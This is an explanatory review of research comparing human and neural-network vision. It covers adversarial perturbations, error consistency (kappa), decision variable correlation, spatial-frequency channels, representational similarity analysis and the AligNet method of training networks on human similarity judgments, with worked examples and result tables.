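Robust training has less favourable results in vision. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made models of fMRI responses more robust but less accurate at predicting brain activity. Whether robust training helps may depend on the sense being modelled, how researchers apply the training, or which stimuli they use to measure accuracy.

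### Which mismatches each method can detect

Perturbations and metamers test for opposite mismatches, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust to perturbations, but it does badly on the metamer test because it gives random noise the same answer as a photograph of a cat.

Metamers can also show at which layer a network starts discarding information people need, which an attack on the network's final answer cannot show. Controversial stimuli do not rely on the assumption that a small change leaves the object recognisable, which Bartoldson and colleagues found is sometimes false. People judge what each image shows, so the experimenter does not need to know the right answer in advance.

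Perturbations start from a real photograph and change it by a known amount, so researchers can report how small a change makes a model fail and measure how sensitive people are to the same change. A metamer that looks like noise gives no comparable figure, and such an image rarely appears in photographs. Perturbations can also reveal weak agreement between people and models, as when they slightly shifted people's choices in the direction the networks predicted.

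Eigen-distortions can reveal both kinds of mismatch. If people easily see a change that the model predicts will be hardly noticeable, the model is not sensitive enough to that change, as was the case for the deeper layers of VGG16. If people struggle to see a change that the model predicts will be obvious, the model is too sensitive to it. But Berardino and colleagues could test only two patterns per model for each photograph, and an image can change in as many independent directions as it has pixels.

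## Comparing errors on degraded images

Images synthesised from a model's responses efficiently expose mismatches with human perception, but they rarely look like anything a camera would record. Blurred and noisy photographs are closer to ordinary use, and both people and networks make mistakes on them. Networks that are as accurate as people usually fail on different images than people do. In a 2026 test with silhouettes, four commercial models' errors matched people's about as closely as people's errors match one another's. Another 30 models were more accurate than people, but their errors didn't match people's that closely.

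Accuracy only counts correct answers, so a person and a network can be equally accurate but make errors on different images. The person may miss the photographs where an animal's outline fades into the background, while the network misses the ones where noise hides the fur's texture, because the two depend on different information.

### Counting shared errors

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency to compare observers image by image. They mark each answer right or wrong, then measure how much two observers' results agree beyond what would be expected by chance given their accuracies.

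If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a proportion p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the two:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

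κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. Both are right on 70 and both wrong on 10, and each misses another 10 that the other gets right. They agree on 80 images, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which gives

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If they had missed the same 20 images, κ would be 1. If their errors were unrelated, they would have missed about 4 of the same images and κ would be about 0. If they had no errors in common, κ would be −0.25.

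Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a hypothetical second observer that copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and is independent on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that fraction. In the example, the second observer would be copying on 37.5 per cent of the images.

Kappa ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person calls a bear a dog and a network calls it a car, kappa counts them as agreeing. Shared errors are necessary evidence of a shared strategy, but even complete agreement wouldn't prove that the two work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that always return the same list but use different steps.

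### How accuracy affects kappa

Kappa removes the agreement expected by chance, but it still depends on accuracy. If one observer gets 95 per cent of the images right and another gets 60 per cent, they can agree on at most 65 per cent, which happens when the first misses only images that the second also misses. The agreement expected by chance is 59 per cent, so κ can't exceed 0.15. If only one observer makes errors, κ is always 0, and if neither does, the formula divides zero by zero.

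A low κ between a person and a network may therefore mean only that one of them is much more accurate. This problem affects comparisons between two people less, because people's accuracies tend to be similar. Klein and colleagues suggest making the images hard enough that people get half of them right. The expected agreement is then one half whatever the network's accuracy, and κ again equals the fraction of human results that the network copies.

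Kappa is also unstable when both observers are nearly perfect. Suppose two observers classify 99 images. Both are right on 96, both are wrong on one, and each is wrong on one of the remaining two. Adding one image that both get wrong raises their κ from 0.49 to 0.66. If they had been right on about half the images, the same addition would hardly change κ.

Estimating κ precisely takes a lot of data, even at moderate accuracy. In the example with 100 images, a κ of 0.375 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.15 to 0.6. Klein and colleagues show in simulations that the uncertainty still spans about 0.2 with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75 per cent, never above 90.

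### Early comparisons with people

The 2020 study compared ten people with 16 standard convolutional networks on silhouettes, line drawings and photographs in which one object had the texture of another. Pairs of people agreed well beyond chance on which images were hard, and pairs of networks agreed even more. But κ between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the photographs with swapped textures.

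On the swapped textures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. It was slightly higher, at 0.080, between a person and AlexNet, a network from 2012. The study also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that was designed to resemble the brain and led the Brain-Score benchmark at the time. CORnet-S had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so the feedback connections had evidently not made its errors more like those of people.

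*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger version of the comparison, with 90 people, 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, ranging from sketches to photographs with different amounts of blur or noise. The best models now matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets, and training on more images brought the largest improvement. People and models still made different errors, although in many cases the difference was smaller for models trained on more images.

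The data are stronger evidence of a general gap between people and models than of any ranking of models. When Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the 2021 results, people were still more consistent with one another than with the models, but every model's range of plausible scores overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, any of the top ten models except the leader could have been second.

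### Comparing the evidence behind the answers

Signal detection theory separates an observer's evidence from the criterion for acting on it, but κ depends on both. If two observers have identical evidence about every image, but one needs more of it before answering "dog", they will answer differently on some borderline images, and κ will fall below 1 although they perceive the same things.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) directly compare the evidence for a category in a network's responses with the evidence in an animal's brain activity. For two categories, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in the network's internal responses that best separates the two. Each image's position along this direction, called its decision variable, measures how strongly the network's responses favour one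 category. They do the same with recordings from the animal's brain.

Decision variable correlation (DVC) is the correlation between two observers' decision variables, calculated separately for the images in each category. If cars and planes were pooled, any two accurate observers would correlate highly just because both can separate the categories. Among the car images alone, a high correlation means both observers find the same cars plane-like. The final score is the average over all categories and pairs.

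Noise in brain recordings lowers this correlation, so the researchers split each set of neurons or network units into halves and measure how well the halves agree:

corrected DVC = correlation between observers / correlation between halves of the same observer

For example, if two observers correlate at 0.4 and the halves of each correlate at 0.8, the corrected DVC is 0.5.

Qian and colleagues applied the method to existing recordings from two macaques, which had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The recordings came from V4 and IT, two areas late in visual processing.

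| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger image collections with the monkeys | 0.24 |

Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower DVCs with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). The adversarially trained networks closely resembled one another, with an average DVC of 0.69, but were no closer to the monkeys than the standard networks were. These results conflict with the apparent benefit of larger image collections in the 2021 study. Qian and colleagues suggest that larger collections raised κ in that study partly by making networks more accurate on altered images, which reduced the accuracy gap with people.

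Qian and colleagues also doubt that networks agree with one another as much as the 2020 study found. ImageNet classifiers choose from 1,000 labels, so that study averaged the probabilities of related labels to get 16 categories. The averaging made the networks favour some categories heavily, and κ counts a shared bias as agreement. When Qian and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the networks' responses instead of averaging, most of the extra agreement disappeared.

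But κ is based on the network's actual answers, including any bias towards one category, and those answers are what its users get. DVC instead measures the information that an ideal linear classifier could extract from the network, which the network's own output may not use. The animal data are also limited, with about 100 neurons from each of two monkeys that had no task to perform.

### Does late processing in the brain cause the gap?

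Networks predict activity in the visual cortex well, yet they make different errors from people. This could be because networks are good models of the brain's first, rapid response to an image, and the differences arise later, when feedback and memory influence the answer. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) calls this the reconciliation hypothesis. If it is correct, people should make more network-like errors when they have less time.

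Photographs appeared for one of six durations, from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds. A noise mask followed for 200 milliseconds, and people had to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen within 800 milliseconds of the photograph's disappearance. The categories were aeroplane, boat, car, bike, elephant, bear, dog and bird. The typical response took 694 milliseconds from the start of the photograph, compared with 863 in the 2021 study, where people used a mouse.

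The study had fewer than ten observers, but each completed 5,760 trials over two sessions of about two hours. The team inspected about 8,000 photographs by hand and removed any with a wrong or ambiguous label. On the remaining photographs, the networks were at least 98.2 per cent accurate, which is too high for a stable κ. The team therefore relied on versions with added noise or blur, chosen to reduce the networks' accuracy as much as possible without making the task much harder for people.

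The ten networks came from the 2021 benchmark. Four were older convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Five, including two versions of CLIP, used larger image collections or newer designs. The last was BagNet, which can use only small patches of an image and served as an example of a network that should not resemble people.

People recognised 40 per cent of the photographs after 17 milliseconds, when guessing would give 12.5 per cent. At 267 milliseconds they recognised 91 per cent of the noisy photographs and 87 per cent of the blurred ones. At 8.3 milliseconds they were close to guessing, so agreement (κ) was about 0. It then rose with viewing time, without an early peak. Agreement between people and networks never rose above 0.4, and from 17 milliseconds onwards people agreed more with one another than with the networks.

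A κ of 0.4 would be high for a network. In the 2021 data, κ between two people averaged 0.43 on undistorted photographs, or 0.40 after Klein and colleagues removed the ambiguous images. Therefore, 0.4 is an upper limit on what they observed, and agreement between people and networks was typically lower.

They conclude that networks and people differ from an early stage of processing. The time limits make late reasoning an unlikely explanation, but they do not exclude feedback. People took 367 milliseconds to press a highlighted button when they had nothing to recognise, which leaves about 300 of the 694 milliseconds for recognition. Signals take about 100 milliseconds to reach the areas that respond to particular objects, so feedback could still influence the answer during the remaining 200 or so.

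The effect of accuracy on κ also weakens the test at the shortest durations. If a person is right 40 per cent of the time and a newer network 85 per cent, κ can't exceed 0.21, however much their errors overlap. A peak at 17 milliseconds was therefore almost impossible for the newer networks. Human accuracy was closer to theirs at longer durations, so the peak predicted by the hypothesis could still have appeared there, but it did not. The older networks, which performed much worse on noisy and blurred images, allow a fairer comparison with people at short durations.

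Klein and colleagues tested ten networks available by 2021 and found that limiting people's viewing time did not close the gap between human errors and the networks' errors. Limiting viewing time follows Firestone's advice to test people and machines under similar constraints, so the gap is harder to dismiss as a difference in performance rather than competence. Klein and colleagues are also "fairly confident" that no other model trained for accuracy reliably makes more humanlike errors, but their experiment can't establish that, because it covers only those ten networks and none of the large models that answer questions about images in words.

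### Silhouettes and grouping in newer models

Research on newer models suggests that some of them make errors more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested models trained on images from across the web, found κ values of 0 to 0.4 between people and models on a new set of distortions. The best models were more accurate than people, which the study describes as less human-like.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, studied perceptual grouping, or how an observer organises parts into wholes. They tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared them with ten people from an earlier experiment. One task was to name an object from its black silhouette, choosing among 16 categories. Networks that don't produce text could not answer directly, so the researchers compared each network's internal response to a silhouette with its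 average response to each category in a separate set of images.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people. Only four of those matched or exceeded the average κ between two people (0.489). The table lists these four, followed by some of the others.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
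| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how human-like its errors were. SigLIP and CLIP both learn from images and captions. SigLIP was more accurate but shared fewer errors with people. Claude Opus 4.7 also had higher accuracy and lower κ than Opus 4.6.

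A κ of 0.589 means that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, was about as typical as the most typical person, not that it was more human than people are. Each model was compared with the average of all ten people, while individuals ranged from 0.313 to 0.616 when compared with the average of the other nine.

The test used only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend, so it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. The images are also public, so a commercial model may have seen them during training. Memorising the correct labels would raise the model's accuracy but would not explain why it makes the same mistakes as people.

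The other tasks show that agreement on silhouettes doesn't extend to grouping in general. In one task, people and models saw three coloured patches and picked the one least like the others. Always picking the same position would match people's choices 35 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 Pro matched them 76.7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 54.2 per cent of the time. Of seven models with downloadable weights that answer in words, only three beat the 35 per cent baseline, and the best reached 45 per cent.

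Another task asked how many colours of dots a scatterplot contained. People can keep at most 6 to 12 colours apart, but no family of models showed a similar limit. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers had no human answers to the same images. Across the battery, which also included similarity judgments about objects, correlations between model rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

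These results limit what we can conclude about newer models from the 2026 experiment with brief presentations. At least a few large models can make the same errors as humans on one kind of degraded image. Nobody has reported whether they also do so on the noisy and blurred photographs that Klein and colleagues used, although the team has published its data and code.

### Which wrong answers do people and networks give?

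Kappa treats all wrong answers alike, but people and networks can also differ in which wrong answers they give. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures how often two observers make the same misclassification. People shared far fewer misclassifications with each other on severely distorted images than on mildly distorted ones, so the human ceiling for this measure depends on how degraded the images are.

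Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked at the direction of the errors. An observer might call 20 per cent of bears "dog" but only 5 per cent of dogs "bear". The difference of 15 points is a directional confusion. With 16 categories there are 120 pairs to check, and the researchers measured two things:

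- **Breadth** is the share of pairs in which the two error rates differ at all.
- **Strength** is the average difference among those pairs.

The study compared about 83,000 human trials from an earlier experiment with 12 kinds of distortion against results from three standard convolutional networks and several versions of ResNet-50 trained on distorted images. People showed directional confusions in 71 per cent of pairs, with an average difference of 4.2 percentage points. Networks showed them in only 54 per cent of pairs, but with an average difference of 14.1 points. People's errors were spread thinly over many pairs, while the networks tended to give the same few answers to images they could not recognise.

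An overall index combines the two:

asymmetry = ‖C − Cᵀ‖ / ‖C‖

C is the table of error rates, with correct answers set to zero, and Cᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The index is 0 if every confusion is equally common in both directions and about 1.41 if every confusion goes only one way. People averaged 1.04 and networks 1.22. In a further check on 15 newer networks, including transformers, every family scored higher than people.

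Training on distortions brought some versions of ResNet-50 down to the human range on this index, but Caglar and colleagues report that these versions still lacked the broad, weak pattern of human confusions. A model can therefore have a human-like average and still tend to assign many different images to the same wrong category.

Some of the difference may come from how the study counted confusions. Two error rates estimated from a limited number of trials will rarely be exactly equal unless both are zero. Breadth therefore depends heavily on how many pairs an observer ever confuses, whether or not those confusions really run more in one direction than the other. The study also had only one set of human results for each condition, which must combine several people. If each person tended to make different errors, combining them would make human confusions look broader and weaker than any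 individual's. Separate results for each person, with as many trials per person as per network, would show how much of the difference is real.

The study also links directional confusions to how well an observer's answers preserve information about the image as errors increase. In simulations, broad and concentrated confusions had opposite effects at the same accuracy. In the real data, most of these links disappeared once the study accounted for accuracy.

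### Which level of detail does recognition use?

Error patterns show that people and networks differ, but not what information each relies on. Critical-band masking directly tests which spatial frequencies an observer needs. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across an image. Any image combines coarse patterns, such as the overall shape of an elephant, which have low spatial frequencies, with fine patterns, such as the wrinkles in its skin, which have high ones. If noise at one frequency stops an observer from recognising the elephant, the observer must need information at that frequency.

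Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks with this method. They converted 1,100 photographs to grey and reduced the contrast to 20 per cent. They left some photographs without noise and added noise to the rest, at one of four strengths and in one of seven frequency bands, from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The people and networks classified each image into one of 16 categories, and the people had unlimited time.

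For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. A low threshold means recognition depends heavily on that band. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds and took its width as the width of the observer's channel, the range of frequencies the observer uses for recognition.

The human channel was 1.0 octave wide (a twofold range of frequencies), similar to the channel that earlier experiments had found for recognising letters and simple striped patterns. The network channels ranged from 2.3 octaves (about a fivefold range) for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves (about a 63-fold range) for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at very low or very high frequencies could therefore disrupt a network while barely affecting people.

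Adversarial training made the mismatch worse. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained against increasingly large perturbations, the more robust ones had wider channels. The channel's width, central frequency and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in these networks' robustness. Across all 76 networks, the same three properties accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. Networks with narrower channels relied more on shape, as people do.

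Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Their results don't support this for adversarially trained networks, where robustness rose as the channel widened. They did not narrow any network's channel to test the idea.

A wide channel may also reflect general fragility. If a network recognises only slightly more than half of the grey, low-contrast photographs without noise, weak noise in almost any band will push its accuracy below 50 per cent. All its thresholds will then be low, and its channel will look wide even if it relies on some bands more than others. This could affect adversarially trained networks in particular. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training made networks worse at handling ordinary distortions, and that rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 per cent. Adjusting the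 contrast for each network so that all have the same accuracy without noise would help separate fragility from reliance on certain frequencies.

The same adversarially trained networks relied on shape to classify images more than almost any other model in the 2021 study. Whether adversarial training makes a network more humanlike therefore depends on which aspect of perception an experiment measures.

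## Comparing similarity judgments and training models on them

A person and a network can label every photograph the same way but differ in which ones they treat as similar. Accuracy and error consistency can't measure this difference, so researchers compare which images people and networks group together. Networks trained on human similarity judgments match people's judgments much more closely, even on new images and new tasks. But a network can match these judgments while relying on different features, and the main study of such training did not test its networks against adversarial perturbations.

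### From choices to a similarity matrix

In the odd-one-out task, an observer sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The choice shows which two the observer finds most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives three examples. Shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. With lemons, a telephone box and a gazelle, people disagree with one another. With a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

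Suppose ten people see every possible set of three from four images (a cat, a fox, a starfish and a shell) and pick the odd one out in each set. The similarity of two images is the share of judgments in which people left them together. Each pair appears in two sets, so it gets 20 judgments. If people always leave the cat and the fox together, their similarity is 1. If people leave the fox and the starfish together only twice, their similarity is 0.10.

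Suppose a model represents each image by two activations, one for fur and one for sandy colour. The cat is (2, 1), the fox (2, 3), the starfish (0, 3) and the shell (0, 2). A simple measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the matching activations of two images and adds the results. For the cat and the fox, it is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

| Pair | Similarity for people | Similarity for the model |
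|---|---|---|
| Cat and fox | 1.00 | 7 |
| Starfish and shell | 0.85 | 6 |
| Fox and starfish | 0.10 | 9 |
| Cat and starfish | 0.05 | 3 |
| Cat and shell | 0 | 2 |
| Fox and shell | 0 | 6 |

The model's similarity score is highest for the fox and the starfish, so it would pick the cat as the odd one out. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two full columns, which gives 0.36 here. Researchers often use correlations between activations instead of dot products for the model's column, but RSA works the same way. RSA can compare a brain with a network, or two networks of different sizes, because it compares only the similarities, not the activations behind them.

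### What a similarity score can hide

For the same reason, RSA can't show which features produced the similarities. If every animal in a set of photographs is brown and every vehicle is grey, a person who groups them by kind and a model that responds only to colour would produce the same matrix and a perfect correlation. The difference would show up only if the researchers included a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as one of a brown car.

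RSA can also make similar networks look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared networks that computed whether a sum was odd or even with a network that computed only simple features. Under RSA, two of the odd-or-even networks looked more like the simple network than like each other. This can happen because some features account for much more of a network's activity than others, regardless of their importance to its output.

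*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies the problem in networks whose layers only take weighted sums, which makes exact mathematical analysis possible. Doubling one of the first layer's activations and halving the corresponding weight in the next layer changes the similarity matrix but not the output. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably as the weights changed from one solution to another that computed the same function. The scores reliably reflected what the networks computed only when further constraints on the weights left a single possible similarity matrix.

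### The dimensions behind people's and networks' choices

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the features behind similarity judgments. They used 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from the THINGS image collection. These objects form over a billion possible sets of three, so the choices cover less than half a per cent of them. For comparison, the team generated 20 million choices from the activations of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs.

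They then described each object by a list of numbers, one per dimension, none of them negative and most of them zero. If yᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that an observer leaves i and j together when k is the third object is

P(i and j together) = exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ·yₖ) + exp(yⱼ·yₖ)]

If the three dot products are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of the three pairs are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The fitting procedure searched for lists that made the observed choices probable. It started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that were relevant to hardly any object, leaving 68 for people and 70 for the network.

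Two raters looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They judged whether it was semantic (such as "food"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), a mixture or unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. The raters found the same visual bias in four other networks, although it was smaller in CLIP.

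The task instructions probably do not explain people's semantic bias. A preprint of the study, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), describes a check with 622 people, some of whom focused on the object and the rest on the whole image. Choices agreed about as well between the two groups as within the object group. But judging similarity differs from recognising an object, and Mahner and colleagues say people may rely more on visual properties for recognition.

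The RSA correlation between people and VGG-16 was 0.55. A few dimensions matched well, with correlations up to 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. The network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh. The team also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons.

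The team tested what the network's dimensions responded to by editing photographs and predicting the new dimension values from the network's activations. They turned a white toilet black, made some bottles more curved and changed the background behind a manhole. The values mostly rose or fell as the dimensions' labels suggested. Heat maps of the important parts of each image, and synthetic images made to score highly on one dimension, also seemed to confirm the labels. The mismatch in the "animal" dimension appeared only when the team compared the network's values with people's. Testing a label on a few images can show that it is partly right without showing where it fails.

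Some dimensions recur across many networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 models. The most widely shared dimensions were mostly semantic or mixed, and people found no clear meaning in only 4 per cent of them, compared with 78 per cent of the least widely shared. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better. But the unshared dimensions contributed just as much as the shared ones to a model's own similarity matrix, so a typical network relies heavily on features that people can't interpret.

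### Different models with equal scores

Comparisons with brain activity have a similar problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. It used RSA and linear predictivity, which is how well a weighted sum of a model's activations predicts the response in each part of the brain.

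V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels, had the highest overall scores. Two versions of CLIP and a model trained to recover three-dimensional structure came close, despite differing in design, training data and purpose. In most brain regions, several models counted as effectively equivalent to the leader because their average scores fell within the leader's 95 per cent confidence interval. On linear predictivity, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people in almost every region, so that measure could hardly separate them further.

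*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) also found similar overall scores for an adversarially trained network, a version of V-JEPA 2 and a model that answers questions about images, but their strengths differed. Of the three, the adversarially trained network did best on recordings dominated by early visual areas, and the question-answering model did best on data that emphasised later ones.

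Höfling and colleagues propose a further criterion based on how a region relates to the rest of the brain. They take one person's activity in a region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), and compute its similarity to the activity in every visual region of another person's brain. The resulting scores form the region's alignment pattern, which a good model of the region should reproduce.

Suppose V1 in one brain has similarity scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 with four regions of another brain, the first being that brain's V1. Against the same regions, model A scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and model B scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The models tie on V1, but A's scores correlate perfectly with the first brain's, while B's correlation is −0.58 because B resembles the fourth region more than it resembles V1.

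The patterns were consistent from person to person, and every model reproduced them less well than another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2 matched them poorly in most regions despite its high ordinary scores. When a model had to match the leaders on both the ordinary score and the pattern, far fewer candidates remained for most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a high score may be enough for a tool that predicts brain activity, but not to support a claim that the model works like the brain. Their criterion is stricter, but each entry in a pattern is a similarity score, so a model could still match the pattern using different features from the brain's.

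### Training networks on human judgments

If networks group images differently from people, an obvious remedy is to train them on human choices. The difficulty is that THINGS has choices about only 1,854 images. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fine-tuned networks directly on those choices, the networks overfitted and usually became worse at learning new categories. The study, which *Nature* published in 2025, solved this with a method called AligNet:

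1. **Fit a teacher.** The researchers took a large version of SigLIP and left its weights unchanged. They added one linear transformation of its output and adjusted it to match human choices. The training targets were estimated probabilities for each of the three pairs, so the teacher also learned how uncertain people were. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing and a human ceiling of 66.7.
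2. **Generate synthetic judgments.** The teacher processed more than a million ImageNet photographs, and the researchers sorted its responses into clusters. They then drew ten million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs.
3. **Fine-tune the students.** They trained other networks to give the same probabilities as the teacher, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

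As a control, the researchers also trained student models on judgments from SigLIP without the human adjustment. This control uses no human similarity judgments, so any gain from it must come from copying a stronger network.

To test the students, the team collected new judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Five people judged each set of three images. Coarse sets showed three different kinds of object, fine sets showed three images of the same kind, and boundary sets showed two of one kind and one of another. The table gives agreement with the majority choice for two of the students, ViT-B, which had learned to classify labelled photographs, and DINOv2, which had learned without labels. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that answers in words.

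| Observer | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, against the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B, original | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-B, control | 56.2% | 57.0% | 91.7% |
| ViT-B, AligNet | 67.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% |
| DINOv2, original | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| DINOv2, control | 49.4% | 55.3% | 88.5% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 68.6% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |

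The original ViT-B was barely above chance on coarse sets. AligNet raised its score by nearly 32 points, but the control, which used no human judgments, raised it by 20. For DINOv2, the control made agreement worse at all three levels, so the human data were essential. The gains were smaller on fine sets, which is expected because the THINGS choices mostly compare different kinds of object.

The AligNet students scored above the human ceiling on the coarse and boundary sets. This is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority, so an observer who always gave the most popular answer would outscore a typical person.

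The improvement carried over to other tasks. In one earlier experiment, people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar objects lay close together. The correlation between ViT-B's similarities and those from the arrangements rose from 0.06 to 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the control. The students also became less certain about the sets that people took longer to judge. On coarse sets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and human response times reached about 0.5, up from near zero for most of the original networks.

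### Generalisation and robustness

AligNet also helped with ordinary classification. With one labelled example per class, classifier accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. The students did better, too, when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as other breeds of dog. Most of the one-example gain came from copying SigLIP, but AligNet still beat the control in 80 of 110 comparisons.

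Robustness improved mainly on unusual photographs. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. On images with blur, noise and other distortions, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points on average, and the SigLIP students became slightly less accurate.

Muttenthaler and colleagues report no test with computed adversarial perturbations, and their ImageNet-A results can't substitute for one. A ViT-B with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist perturbations, scored 8.8 per cent on ImageNet-A, lower than a ViT-B with ordinary training (11.3) or one fine-tuned with AligNet (15.2).

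Other evidence gives little reason to assume that AligNet protects against attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 models with perturbations of up to 1 level and compared their robustness with their scores on Brain-Score. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7 per cent under the weakest attack and had no reliable relationship with robustness under the stronger ones. Scores on many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness. These correlations across existing models do not show how training on human judgments would affect any one of them.

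*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) provides more direct evidence that adversarial training affects similarity judgments. It found that adversarial fine-tuning improved the agreement of CLIP and DINO networks with human similarity judgments by 3 to 7 per cent. This does not mean that training on human judgments makes networks robust.

### Does the network perceive as people do?

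An AligNet student has clearly done more than memorise human answers. It learned from photographs that the THINGS participants never judged, and its agreement with people extends to new images, other tasks and response times. Before training, ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. After training, it placed them closer to other animals.

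Nearly all of this evidence concerns what objects are rather than how they look. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the students' early layers on small image patches with different distortions. Agreement with human judgments changed by less than 2 points on every type of distortion. The training mainly reorganised the later layers, which suggests it made the students' categories more humanlike without much changing the visual information they start from.

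The most demanding test in the study used 200 pairs of photographs to which an AligNet student and its control assigned very different similarities. The ratings of 49 new participants correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.12 with the control's. But the researchers had told participants to ignore superficial visual features, and AligNet was meant to teach models to judge similarity in that way. The photographs were also natural, so appearance and category were often correlated.

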